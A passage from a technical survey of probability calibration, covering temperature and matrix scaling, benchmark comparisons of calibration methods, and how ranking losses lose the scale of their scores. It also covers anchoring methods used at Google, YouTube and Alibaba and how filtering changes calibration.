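Temperature scaling fails when the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set. The log loss then keeps falling as the temperature T approaches 0, and the fitted correction turns every score into 0 or 1. This can easily happen with a small calibration set, since a classifier that is right 99% of the time has a 61% chance of making no errors in 50 cases. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or slightly smoothing the labels. The method also can't correct a model that consistently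 favours one class too much, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature.

Language models use the same formula, but to control how varied their text is. A user usually sets the temperature by hand, and the software applies it separately to each token (a word or part of a word). This differs from applying the temperature to the probabilities of whole responses. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token example in which raising the temperature over part of its range makes the output as a whole less varied.

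### Methods for many classes

With K classes, each case has K logits, and temperature scaling divides them all by the temperature T before applying softmax. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. At T = 2.59, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22.

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, replacing zₖ with aₖzₖ + bₖ. Matrix scaling replaces the whole list of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K × K matrix, so the corrected logit for one class can depend on the logits of all the others. It has K² + K parameters, which is 110 for ten classes and 10,100 for a hundred. Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 calibration images for CIFAR-100, and matrix scaling raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues,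 2025) keeps all of these parameters but constrains them with separate penalties on the diagonal of W, the rest of W and the offsets. The strength of the penalties depends on the numbers of cases and classes.

Any two-class method can also handle many classes through the "one versus rest" approach, which corrects each class's probability separately and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Method | Parameters | Does it preserve order? | Main failure |
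|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | One per bin | No | Noisy bins; loses differences within bins |
| Isotonic regression | One per step | Yes, but creates ties | Overfits small calibration sets |
| Platt scaling on logits | 2 | Yes, if a is positive | Same strength of correction for high and low scores |
| Beta calibration | 3 | Yes, with a and b positive | Cannot follow irregular errors |
| Quadratic scaling | 3 | Not always | Can reverse extreme scores |
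| Temperature scaling | 1 | Yes, among the classes of each case | Cannot correct a bias towards one class |
| Vector scaling | 2K | No | Can change the predicted class |
| Matrix scaling | K² + K | No | Overfits when there are many classes |

With two classes, preserving order means that a case with a higher score than another still has a higher score after the correction. With more classes, there is also the order of the classes within each case. Temperature scaling never changes this order, so the predicted class stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only method with this guarantee among those that apply a linear function to the logits or log-probabilities. But temperature scaling can change the order of the cases by top probability. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 for two classes and 0 for seven others, and another has 0.6 for one class and 0.05 for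 each of the remaining eight. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.53 and 0.30, so the first case now ranks higher. This can change which cases go to a human reviewer if they are chosen by top probability.

A correction also works less well when the calibration data differ from the cases the model is later used on. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that a model can remain confidently wrong after post-hoc calibration when the data change.

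### How well the methods work

Small studies of these methods have often contradicted one another. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, with nearly 2,000 experiments. Each experiment pairs a trained model with a dataset, fits every applicable correction to the model's predictions on one part of the data, and tests each correction on another part. Most experiments use tabular data (rows and columns), and 41 use images.

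The benchmark ranks methods by post-hoc improvement, the loss before correction minus the loss after it. The main loss is the Brier score, which combines calibration error with refinement error. No function of a model's scores can lower the refinement error, so a correction that lowers the loss must lower the calibration error.

ECE is less suitable because it doesn't measure how much useful information a correction removes. Replacing all of predictor B's scores with 0.5 would reduce its calibration error to 0 but make it useless. Its Brier score would stay at 0.25, so the post-hoc improvement would be 0, compared with 0.04 for the proper correction to 0.7 and 0.3. Similarly, on the benchmark's two-class problems with classical tabular models, histogram binning with equal numbers of cases per bin reduced ECE more than any other method, by 2.4 percentage points, yet it made the Brier score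 worse.

The table gives the average post-hoc improvement in Brier score for some of the methods. A negative number means that the correction did harm.

| Method | Classical tabular models | Newer tabular models | Image models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two classes** | | | |
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.0025 | 0.0321 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 | 0.0025 | 0.0317 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.0339 |
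| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 | 0.0014 | 0.0281 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | 0.0015 | 0.0302 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.0044 | −0.0030 | 0.0260 |
| **More than two classes** | | | |
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.0063 | 0.0002 | 0.0517 |
| Vector scaling | 0.0050 | 0.0000 | 0.0483 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0041 | −0.0002 | 0.0409 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.0004 | −0.0006 | −0.1012 |

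Berta and colleagues base their main ranking on how often each method beats the others, so that a few experiments with large errors don't dominate. For two classes, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration rank highest, followed by a method that fits a smooth spline curve. For more than two classes, structured matrix scaling ranks first. It has as many parameters as plain matrix scaling, so its advantage comes from the penalties. Smooth corrections generally beat those with steps, and centred isotonic regression beats ordinary isotonic regression. General-purpose learning methods such as boosted trees mostly do worse than methods designed for calibration, although limiting the size of the trees and forcing them to preserve the order of the scores helps.

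How much correction helps depends far more on the model than on which of the leading methods is used. For classical tabular models with two classes, even the largest average improvement, 0.0036, is smaller than its 95% margin of error, 0.0039. On these models, the leading methods beat about 60% of the other methods, while leaving the scores uncorrected beat about half. Image models gain roughly ten times as much as these tabular models.

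On ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, matrix scaling would have about a million parameters, so Berta and colleagues did not run it. The best method took a weighted average of the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes. Most one-versus-rest methods made the predictions worse, and histogram binning with equal counts lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points.

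Fitting corrections to raw logits also caused a problem on ImageNet. Adding the same constant to all of a case's logits doesn't change its probabilities, but vector scaling multiplies that constant by a different number for each class, so the corrected probabilities depend on it. On ImageNet, vector scaling never improved a model when fitted to raw logits. When fitted to log-probabilities, it neither improved nor worsened models on average.

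The team that ranked the methods had also proposed two of them, quadratic scaling and structured matrix scaling, which is some reason for caution about the rankings. The team has published the data and code for others to check. It also lists several limits. Every method ran with fixed settings, and some might do better with tuning. The rankings are for calibration of the whole list of probabilities and might differ for top-class calibration. The two-class image experiments use only three datasets, and the comparison leaves out several recent methods and all language models.

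### A second comparison on tabular data

In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested five corrections with 21 kinds of classifier on two-class tabular problems. They reached a similar conclusion about beta calibration but different conclusions about some other methods.

Their best average result came from Venn–Abers prediction, which builds on isotonic regression. For each new case, it fits the regression twice, once as if the case were negative and once as if it were positive. If the two fits give the case scores of p₀ and p₁, the corrected score is p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.64. The gap between p₀ and p₁ shows how much a single case can change the corrected score.

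| Method | Average change in log loss | Share of runs in which log loss improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |

Isotonic regression slightly increased log loss on average. Venn–Abers was less likely than beta calibration to do serious harm, but it more than doubled the computing time needed for predictions.

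In CalArena, by contrast, Venn–Abers did only slightly better than no correction on tabular data, and Platt scaling was among the leaders. The results for Platt scaling may differ partly because the studies used different versions of it. In CalArena, applying Platt scaling to probabilities instead of logits cut its average gain on newer tabular models from 0.0025 to 0.0005. The mix of models also affects the results. Manokhin and Grønhaug averaged their percentages over all 21 classifiers, including weak ones such as naive Bayes, which leave more room for improvement. The strongest models, including CatBoost (a boosted-tree method) and TabICL (a neural network pretrained for tabular data), seldom benefited from any correction.

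Some of that apparent harm may come from the experiment's design. Manokhin and Grønhaug trained the corrected models on fewer cases than the uncorrected ones, because they set some aside for calibration, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the smaller training set from that of the correction. CalArena avoids this problem by comparing the same trained model before and after correction, but its figures leave out what the model might have gained from also training on the calibration data. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) proposes fitting the correction during training, which requires no held-out calibration data.

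## Why do ranking models lose the scale of their scores, and how is it restored?

Search engines, online shops and advertising systems use ranking models to score items and sort them. Sorting depends only on the order of the scores, so many training methods for ranking don't tie the scores to any particular level. A ranker's scores may not even be probabilities, unlike the outputs of a badly calibrated classifier.

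A training example for a ranking model consists of a query, a list of items such as web pages, products or ads, and a label for each item. The label may be whether a user clicked the item or a relevance grade, for example from 0 to 4.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

A pointwise loss compares each item's score with that item's own label, usually with log loss on the sigmoid σ(s) for clicks and squared error for grades. Yan and colleagues call a loss scale calibrated if the scores that minimize it are scale calibrated. Both losses meet this definition, since squared error is lowest when the score equals the item's expected label, and log loss is lowest when σ(s) equals the item's click rate.

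A pairwise loss looks only at differences between scores. The best known is RankNet, which adds the following term for every pair in which item i has a higher label than item j:

ln(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

If item i scores 3 and item j scores 1, the term is 0.13. It is also 0.13 if they score 1,003 and 1,001.

A listwise loss treats the whole list at once. The softmax loss is

−Σᵢ yᵢ ln(e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)),

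where yᵢ is the label of item i. It is lowest when each item's softmax probability equals its share of the list's total expected label.

Pairwise and listwise losses usually produce better rankings because they directly penalize ordering mistakes. The standard measure of ranking quality is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. An item with label y contributes (2^y − 1)/log₂(position + 1), so good items count for more near the top. The sum of these contributions is divided by its value for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking has an NDCG of 1. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten positions.

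### Why an ad auction needs true click rates

If advertisers pay only for clicks, the expected income from showing an ad is its bid times its click rate. Suppose ad A bids $1 per click and has a click rate of 10%, while ad B bids $4 and has a click rate of 2%. A is worth 10 cents each time it appears and B is worth 8, so A should win. Adding 2.3 to both logits multiplies the predicted odds of a click by ten. The predicted click rates become 53% and 17%, which are still in the right order, but the ads seem to be worth 53 and 68 cents, so B wins.

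Predicted click rates also affect prices. In one common kind of auction, the winner pays the lowest price per click at which it would still have won. For A this is 80 cents, because 10% of 80 cents equals B's 8 cents. If the model predicted twice the click rate for A and the same rate for B, A would pay 40 cents.

*An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025) lists the same dangers of badly ordered ads, lost revenue and wrong prices. Spotify's system fits a separate temperature for each prediction task, which calibrated about as well as more complex methods and was faster to fit. *MLPlatt* (Bajger, Dusek and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to predict click rates. Search pages on the Polish shopping site Allegro mix ads with ordinary products, and the method that places them needs ranking scores that are probabilities.

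Because of these needs, advertising systems have mostly kept pointwise losses, even where other losses would have ranked ads better.

### What the ranking losses leave open

RankNet and the softmax loss depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score in a list doesn't change the loss. Yan and colleagues call such losses translation-invariant. ApproxNDCG, which replaces the positions in the NDCG formula with a smooth function of score differences, is another example. This property is harmless in a softmax classifier, where the probabilities of a fixed set of classes must add up to 1, but the click rates of the ads on a page have no required total, so score differences alone don't determine them.

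Shifting every score by the same amount does not rule out scale calibration, although Yan and colleagues conclude that a loss that is invariant to some transformation of the scores cannot be scale calibrated. Their proof has a gap because it assumes that one function f must convert both the original and the transformed scores into expected labels, while their definition only requires that some suitable f exists for each set of scores. If every score is 5 too high, for example, f(s − 5) gives the same expected labels that f(s) gave before.

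The conclusion still holds for these ranking losses because they treat each query separately, so the scores for each query can shift by a different amount. Suppose the three items for one query have expected labels of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the three for another have 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Each item's share of its list's total is the same in both lists, so the scores −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30 minimize the softmax loss for both. An item with a score of −0.51 then has an expected label of 0.6 in one list and 0.06 in the other, and no single function of the score can return both values.

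RankNet has the same problem. If people click on items independently of one another, its loss is lowest when the difference between two scores equals the difference between the logits of their click rates. That difference is 1.39 both for click rates of 50% and 20% and for click rates of 20% and 5.9%. With enough data, comparisons within a list can determine the differences between its scores, but not their common level.

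### Score drift

Many companies train their rankers continually as new clicks come in. Each update uses a small batch of data and moves all the scores a little. The loss penalizes changes that make the order worse, but not a shift of every score in a list by the same amount, so small shifts can accumulate. Yan and colleagues argue that the average score will therefore keep moving towards plus or minus infinity. Their argument relies on an approximate description of training near the optimum, and it shows that nothing prevents this drift, not that it always happens.

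In experiments on Istella, a public dataset of search results, the scores drifted over 100,000 training steps. The average score reached the order of 10 with RankNet, 1,000 with the softmax loss and 10,000 with ApproxNDCG.

Large scores cause numerical problems because computers store numbers with limited precision. In another Istella experiment, the softmax model's squared error was 16.8 million, so a typical score was about 4,100 away from its label. Near 4,100, neighbouring numbers in bfloat16, a compact format common in neural network training, are 32 apart, so rounding to that format would erase most of the score differences that determine the ranking.

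Post-hoc calibration can't recover differences lost to rounding. Penalizing large weights slows the drift, but Yan and colleagues found that it didn't calibrate the scores and could make the ranking worse.

### Three ways to anchor the scores during training

Yan and colleagues tested three remedies, all of which add something to the training that fixes the level of the scores.

The model minimizes a **combined loss**, which is α times a ranking loss plus (1 − α) times a pointwise loss. The pointwise loss sets the level of the scores, and α controls the balance between ranking and calibration. *Hierarchical Group-wise Ranking Framework for Recommendation Models* (2025) traces the idea to Twitter, which combined log loss with a pairwise loss to predict clicks in its timeline.

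The network has two output layers, one trained with the pointwise loss and the other with the ranking loss. They share all the earlier layers, so the ranking loss still influences what the network learns. After training, only the pointwise output is used.

**A virtual item.** Every list gets an extra item with a fixed score of 0 and a fixed label y₀, and the softmax loss then runs over the longer list. Shifting the real items now changes their distance from the virtual one, so it changes the loss. At the minimum, each item's softmax probability is its share of the total label, including y₀:

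e^(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)) = yᵢ / (y₀ + Σⱼ yⱼ),

where yᵢ now stands for the item's expected label. The virtual item's own probability is 1/(1 + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)), which must equal y₀/(y₀ + Σⱼ yⱼ). Dividing the first equation by the second gives e^(sᵢ) = yᵢ/y₀, so

sᵢ = ln(yᵢ/y₀).

The increasing function f(s) = y₀e^s therefore recovers the expected label of every item for every query. The table applies this to the two lists above, with y₀ = 0.5. The constants c and d can take any value.

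| Query | Expected label | Best score, plain softmax loss | Best score with virtual item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −0.51 + c | 0.18 |
| First | 0.3 | −1.20 + c | −0.51 |
| First | 0.1 | −2.30 + c | −1.61 |
| Second | 0.06 | −0.51 + d | −2.12 |
| Second | 0.03 | −1.20 + d | −2.81 |
| Second | 0.01 | −2.30 + d | −3.91 |

For the first query, the loss at the best scores is 1.85. Raising all three scores by 1 increases it to 2.00, and lowering them by 1 increases it to 2.03.

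When RankNet includes a virtual item with its score fixed at 0, comparing each real item with it adds a log loss to the usual pairwise loss. With clicks as labels and y₀ just above 0, this is ordinary log loss on clicks, so the total is the combined loss again.

### How well the anchors work

Yan and colleagues compared the methods on Istella and on Web30K, another public dataset. Each has more than 30,000 queries, with an average of 316 documents per query in Istella and 119 in Web30K. The relevance grades run from 0 to 4. The models predicted these grades in one set of tests and only whether the grade was above 0 in the other. All the ranking losses here are softmax losses. ECE is calculated for each query, with its documents divided into ten bins, and then averaged over queries.

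| Method | Web30K NDCG@10 | Web30K ECE | Istella NDCG@10 | Istella ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes/no labels** | | | | |
| Pointwise loss | 0.457 | 0.114 | 0.638 | 0.018 |
| Softmax loss | 0.500 | 0.543 | 0.698 | 0.596 |
| Softmax loss, then Platt scaling | 0.500 | 0.149 | 0.698 | 0.024 |
| Combined loss | 0.497 | 0.126 | 0.686 | 0.021 |
| Two output layers | 0.495 | 0.127 | 0.662 | 0.023 |
| Virtual item | 0.501 | 0.160 | 0.698 | 0.023 |
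| **Grades from 0 to 4** | | | | |
| Pointwise loss | 0.496 | 0.188 | 0.679 | 0.054 |
| Softmax loss | 0.500 | 123.3 | 0.698 | 955.4 |
| Softmax loss, then Platt scaling | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.698 | 0.062 |
| Combined loss | 0.498 | 0.200 | 0.684 | 0.197 |
| Two output layers | 0.501 | 0.184 | 0.691 | 0.103 |
| Virtual item | 0.501 | 0.225 | 0.699 | 0.061 |

The virtual item ranks as well as the plain softmax loss and removes most of that loss's calibration error. Platt scaling also works well on these datasets, and on Web30K it calibrates better than the virtual item with both kinds of label. With graded labels on Istella, Platt scaling is far better calibrated than the combined loss or the two output layers, and it ranks better too. With yes/no labels, those two methods are better calibrated than Platt scaling on both datasets, but they rank worse than it does on Istella.

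Some of the ECE is due to chance. A Web30K query has about 12 documents per bin, and roughly half of all documents have a positive yes/no label, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.1. The pointwise model's 0.114 may therefore be almost entirely due to chance. Differences between the methods are more informative than the ECE values themselves.

The methods also respond differently to tuning. In the combined loss, raising α improves ranking up to a point but steadily worsens calibration. The model with two output layers stays well calibrated at every setting tested, while the virtual-item method continues to rank well. Calibration on Web30K was best at an intermediate value of y₀ within the tested range of about 0.005 to 0.02, although in theory the choice shouldn't matter because f(s) = y₀e^s adjusts for it.

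The strongest evidence for anchoring during training comes from Google's search ads. Yan and colleagues trained models continually on five months of clicks, long enough for drift to build up, and compared them with the pointwise model Google was using at the time. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen clicked ad scores higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one, here averaged over queries.

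| Method | Average predicted click rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss | −99.6% | −1.8% |
| Softmax loss, then Platt scaling | 0.0% | −1.8% |
| Combined loss | 0.0% | +0.9% |

Platt scaling restored the average predicted click rate but not the ranking quality lost to unstable training. The combined loss improved the ranking without changing the average predicted click rate, and Google adopted it. In this system, even a 0.5% gain in AUC has a large effect on the business. The test didn't include the virtual item or the two output layers, and it checked only that the average prediction matched the old model's, which is much weaker than checking calibration at every score.

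### Making the two losses agree

Combining log loss with the softmax loss may pull the scores in two directions, because the two losses have different minima, as Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*. For click rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, log loss is lowest when the scores are the logits 0.41, −0.85 and −2.20, which have gaps of 1.25 and 1.35. The softmax loss is lowest when the gaps are 0.69 and 1.10, so no set of scores minimizes both.

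The conflict between the two losses is slight when few people click, as with most ads. For click rates of 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.1%, the best score gaps under the two losses differ by only about 0.003. Combining log loss with RankNet avoids the conflict if clicks are independent, because both losses are then lowest when the score gaps equal the differences between the logits of the click rates.

Bai, Jagerman and colleagues remove the conflict by replacing e^s with σ(s) in the listwise loss:

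−(1/C) Σᵢ yᵢ ln(σ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ σ(sⱼ)),

where C is the sum of the labels in the list. They argue that this loss is lowest when the values of σ(s) are in the same proportions as the click rates, which is also true at the minimum of log loss. It can't fix the level alone, since predictions of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 fit it as well as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so they still combine it with log loss.

The agreement isn't always exact, because dividing by C gives less weight to each click in lists with several clicks. Suppose two items have independent click rates of 0.8 and 0.4. The first item's share of the predictions should be 0.67, but the listwise loss is lowest when its share is 0.73. The two losses would agree exactly without the division by C.

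On three public datasets with yes/no labels, the new combination had the highest NDCG@10 and a lower ECE than log loss plus softmax (0.128 compared with 0.151 on Web30K). In a larger test on YouTube Search, both combinations improved NDCG@10 by about 0.14% over log loss alone, but adding the softmax loss made log loss 0.13% worse, while adding the new listwise loss made it only 0.03% worse. In a live experiment with millions of users, the new combination raised the share of clicks that came from search by 0.66%, and YouTube adopted it.

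*Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model* (Sheng, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes Alibaba's approach, JRC, which gives each item two logits instead of one score, t₁ for "clicked" and t₀ for "not clicked". The predicted click rate is σ(t₁ − t₀), which the model learns with log loss. A listwise loss also compares the t₁ of each clicked item with the t₁ of every item shown in the same session, and the t₀ of each unclicked item with every t₀ in the session.

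Adding the same amount to both of an item's logits changes the listwise loss but not the item's predicted click rate, so training can make this adjustment to improve ranking without disturbing calibration. The listwise loss also lets the model learn from sessions without clicks, which the softmax loss ignores.

The table shows results for Alibaba's own advertising data, with 1.8 billion training examples. Here AUC is calculated for each user and then averaged.

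| Method | AUC | Average prediction ÷ true click rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise loss | 0.664 | 1.12 | 0.0021 |
| RankNet | 0.671 | 25.0 | 0.452 |
| Listwise softmax loss | 0.671 | 27.2 | 0.488 |
| Log loss plus pairwise loss | 0.667 | 1.13 | 0.0024 |
| JRC | 0.671 | 1.10 | 0.0018 |

JRC ranks almost as well as the models trained only with ranking losses and is slightly better calibrated than the pointwise model. In a live test, it increased the click rate by 4.4% and revenue per thousand ads shown by 2.4%.

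A translation-invariant loss doesn't always give badly calibrated scores. On a smaller public dataset from the shopping site Taobao, RankNet's ECE was 0.023, almost the same as the pointwise model's 0.022. But the loss does not keep the scores at the right level, and on another dataset RankNet's ECE was 0.278.

One practical drawback of JRC is that items from the same session must be in the same training batch. Alibaba had to reorganize its stream of training data to collect each user's examples over ten-minute windows.

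### Calibrators that use more than the score

Post-hoc calibration remains attractive because it leaves the ranker unchanged. But Platt scaling and isotonic regression each fit one function to all scores, so they cannot undo a shift that differs from query to query. A calibrator that also receives information about the query can correct for these shifts.

Bajger and colleagues' method, MLPlatt, uses a small neural network that takes the ranker's score and features of the search, such as the query, the user and the device. The score is its only information about the item. All items on the same results page therefore go through the same function, and their order stays the same as long as that function is increasing. Training penalizes the network whenever a higher score would lead to a lower predicted click rate, but this doesn't guarantee that the function is increasing. On data from Allegro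 and AliExpress, MLPlatt's ECE, measured separately for each device or country and then averaged, was over 10% lower than that of other methods.

The calibrator in *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses item features. It integrates the output of a neural network, which is always positive, up to the logit of the original score. The integral of a positive function always increases, so for any fixed set of features, a higher score gives a higher corrected probability, but the order of items with different features can change. The training loss is log loss plus a penalty on the squared gap between the average prediction and the average label in each of several bins.

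| Method | Avazu AUC | Avazu ECE | AliCCP AUC | AliCCP ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.741 | 0.0413 | 0.635 | 0.0202 |
| Platt scaling | 0.741 | 0.0109 | 0.635 | 0.0078 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.741 | 0.0088 | 0.635 | 0.0078 |
| Unconstrained monotonic calibration | 0.752 | 0.0033 | 0.637 | 0.0058 |

Avazu and AliCCP are public datasets of clicks on ads and products. The method raises AUC, so it does more than recalibrate, since a single increasing function of the score can't change the order of the items. The calibrator is in effect a small second ranker trained on more recent data. Most of its advantage comes from the features, since without them its ECE on Avazu rises to 0.0080 and its AUC falls back to 0.741.

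The guarantee that order is preserved is also weaker than it sounds. In these experiments, the ranker and the calibrator both used all the categorical features, so two items with identical features would already have had identical scores and no order to preserve.

Kuaishou tested the method for a week in the video search of its short-video app, which combines several predictions into a final ranking. The method increased total watch time by 0.41% and the click rate by 0.17% compared with a smoothed form of isotonic regression.

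*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar calibration layer for job and people search, an isotonic-style model with added features. It corrects the scores of a small language model that ranks the top 250 results. For each result, it gives one overall probability and 25 more, one for each position in which the result might appear. After calibration, the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes was closer to 1.

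Including a result's position raised the AUC for clicks on jobs from 0.670 to 0.710. People click more on results near the top, so position helps to predict clicks whatever the quality of the job. The increase therefore doesn't mean that LinkedIn became much better at judging jobs.

### Rankers that read text

The experiments on Web30K and Istella used small networks that receive a few hundred numbers about each document. Rankers that read the text are much larger and often have far fewer graded queries for training. Yu and colleagues had 97 training queries in the TREC collection and 48 in NTCIR, compared with nearly 19,000 in Web30K. Because memory was also limited, each training list included only a few of the query's irrelevant documents. Under these conditions, training BERT (a 2018 language model) on TREC with the virtual-item loss gave worse rankings and worse class-balanced calibration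 than an existing text ranker with no calibration.

Their alternative is to have a large language model explain the relevance of each document. In the "literal" version, the model judges whether the document is relevant and gives reasons. In the "conditional" version, it argues both that the document is relevant and that it isn't. The method samples several explanations and combines them, keeping only sentences that add something new, so disagreements between the samples remain in the text. BERT, trained with the virtual-item loss, then scores this text instead of the query and document.

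The results for TREC, which has grades from 0 to 3, depend on the measure used. Class-balanced ECE averages the ECEs calculated separately for the documents of each true grade. Yu and colleagues introduced it because a model can get a low ordinary ECE by giving scores close to the most common grade, and 58% of the documents have the lowest grade.

| Method | NDCG@10 | ECE | Class-balanced ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
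| Existing ranker, no calibration | 0.494 | 0.320 | 1.205 |
| Existing ranker, then Platt scaling | 0.494 | 0.125 | 1.141 |
| BERT on the original text, virtual item | 0.327 | 0.266 | 1.253 |
| BERT on literal explanations, virtual item | 0.529 | 0.067 | 0.996 |
| BERT on conditional explanations, virtual item | 0.534 | 0.428 | 0.862 |

Literal explanations improve on the other approaches in every column. Conditional explanations have the lowest class-balanced ECE, but their ordinary ECE is worse than the uncalibrated ranker's.

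Class-balanced ECE groups documents by their true grade rather than by their score, so it doesn't measure calibration as defined in this report. Suppose half of the documents with a score of 1.5 have grade 0 and the other half have grade 3. The score is calibrated, but it is 1.5 away from the true grade in both groups, so the class-balanced ECE is 1.5. The measure includes refinement error as well as calibration error. The literal explanations more clearly improve calibration, but generating several for each document is too slow for most live search systems.

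### Two other meanings of "calibrated"

Research on ranking and classification also uses "calibrated" in two senses that don't concern matching a score to its target. The first comes from learning theory, where a surrogate loss is an easily optimized substitute for the error one cares about. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call such a loss "classification-calibrated" if minimizing it always gives a score with the correct sign, and therefore the correct yes/no decision. The hinge loss used in support vector machines meets this condition even though its best scores are just −1 and 1, which don't give probabilities. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, study the corresponding condition for ranking and show that many common surrogate losses can lead to the wrong order even with unlimited data. The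 second sense concerns the mix of items in a list, and comes from the "calibrated recommendations" that Harald Steck of Netflix proposed in 2018. As *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) recounts, Steck imagined a person who watches romance films 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time. A system that recommends only the likeliest choices might offer only romance, whereas a calibrated list would be 70% romance and 30% action. The mismatch is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two mixes are the same and about 0.15 for a list with nine romances and one action film.

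## Does a calibrated score stay calibrated after items are filtered?

A score can be calibrated for all the candidates and badly miscalibrated for the ones that remain after filtering, because calibration is an average over a particular set of items. Ranking systems usually apply several more steps after scoring, and each step changes that set. For example, an advertising system may drop ads that break a rule or that another model rates poorly before comparing the rest in an auction.

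Suppose a model gives 100 ads a score of 0.6, and 60 of them are relevant to the user's search. A filter that uses information the model lacks then keeps 50 of the ads, of which 20 are relevant. Those 50 ads still have a score of 0.6, but only 40% of them are relevant.

### How much error a filter adds

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, derive a formula for this error. Let R = Y − S be the residual, which is the target minus the score. Let A be 1 if an item survives the filter and 0 if it does not, and let B be a bin of similar scores. Then

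E[R | A = 1, B] = E[R | B] + Cov(R, A | B) / Pr(A = 1 | B).

The mean residual of the surviving items is the mean residual before filtering, plus the covariance between residual and survival divided by the share of items that survive.

The product RA equals R for survivors and 0 for all other items, so its average over the bin, E[RA | B], is the survival rate times the survivors' mean residual. The covariance is E[RA | B] minus the product of E[R | B] and the survival rate. Dividing by the survival rate and rearranging gives the formula.

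In the example, each relevant ad has a residual of 0.4 and each irrelevant one −0.6, so the mean over all 100 ads is 0. The survivors' residuals add up to 20 × 0.4 − 30 × 0.6 = −10, and dividing by 100 gives E[RA | B] = −0.1. This is also the covariance, because the mean residual is 0. Half of the ads survive, so the survivors' mean residual is −0.1/0.5 = −0.2, which equals the 40% of survivors that are relevant minus the score of 0.6.

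A small covariance can cause just as much miscalibration if the filter is strict. When only 5% of items pass, a covariance of −0.01 produces a mean residual of −0.2.

### When calibration survives

A calibrated score stays calibrated exactly when the covariance is zero at every score. This holds if the filter uses only the score, for example by keeping every item that scores above 0.5. It also holds if the score is the true probability given a set of features and the filter uses only those features. More generally, it holds whenever survival gives no further information about the target once the score is known.

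Filtering can break calibration even when the model has the same features as the filter, because the model may not have made full use of them. For example, the constant score of 0.5 from the first section is calibrated for two equally common kinds of case with true rates of 0.9 and 0.1. If a filter keeps only one kind, every remaining score differs from the true rate by 0.4.

Somani and colleagues count keeping the k highest scores as selection on the score alone, which is right only when all items are in one list. When each user gets a separate list, whether a video with a score of 0.5 makes the list also depends on that user's other scores. Sato (2024), in *Calibrating the Predictions for Top-N Recommendations*, measured the effect with a dataset in which 1,411 users had seen all 3,327 videos. After recalibration on all the videos, one model's ECE was 0.001 overall but 0.070 for the videos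 at the top of users' lists. Among these top videos, high scores were too high and middling scores too low. The overall ECE was still low because most videos scored below 0.1, and because middling scores were too high for videos lower on the lists, which offset the errors in middling scores at the top.

### Where the error comes from

Over all bins together, Somani and colleagues split the survivors' mean residual into three parts:

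E[R | A = 1] = Σ p_b r_b + Σ (p′_b − p_b) r_b + Σ p′_b (r′_b − r_b).

Here p_b is the share of items in bin b before filtering and r_b is their mean residual, while p′_b and r′_b are the same quantities after filtering. The first sum is the inherited error, which was present before filtering. The second is the composition shift, which arises because filtering changes the share of items in each bin. The third is the residual shift, which arises because filtering changes the mean residual within each bin.

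| Score | Items before | Relevant | Mean residual | Items after | Relevant | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 30 | +0.10 | 20 | 6 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 50 | −0.10 | 60 | 24 | −0.20 |

The inherited error is 0 because the two residuals cancel. After filtering, the bins hold 25% and 75% of the items instead of half each, so the composition shift is −0.25 × 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.10 = −0.05. The residual shift is 0.75 × (−0.10) = −0.075. The three terms add up to the survivors' mean residual, −0.125.

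Recalibrating the model on all the candidates would remove the inherited error and the composition shift, since both depend on r_b. It would leave the residual shift, and correcting that requires data on the survivors. Each of the three parts can be positive or negative, so they can cancel, and a total near 0 doesn't prove that the survivors' scores are calibrated.

### What happened at Microsoft Ads

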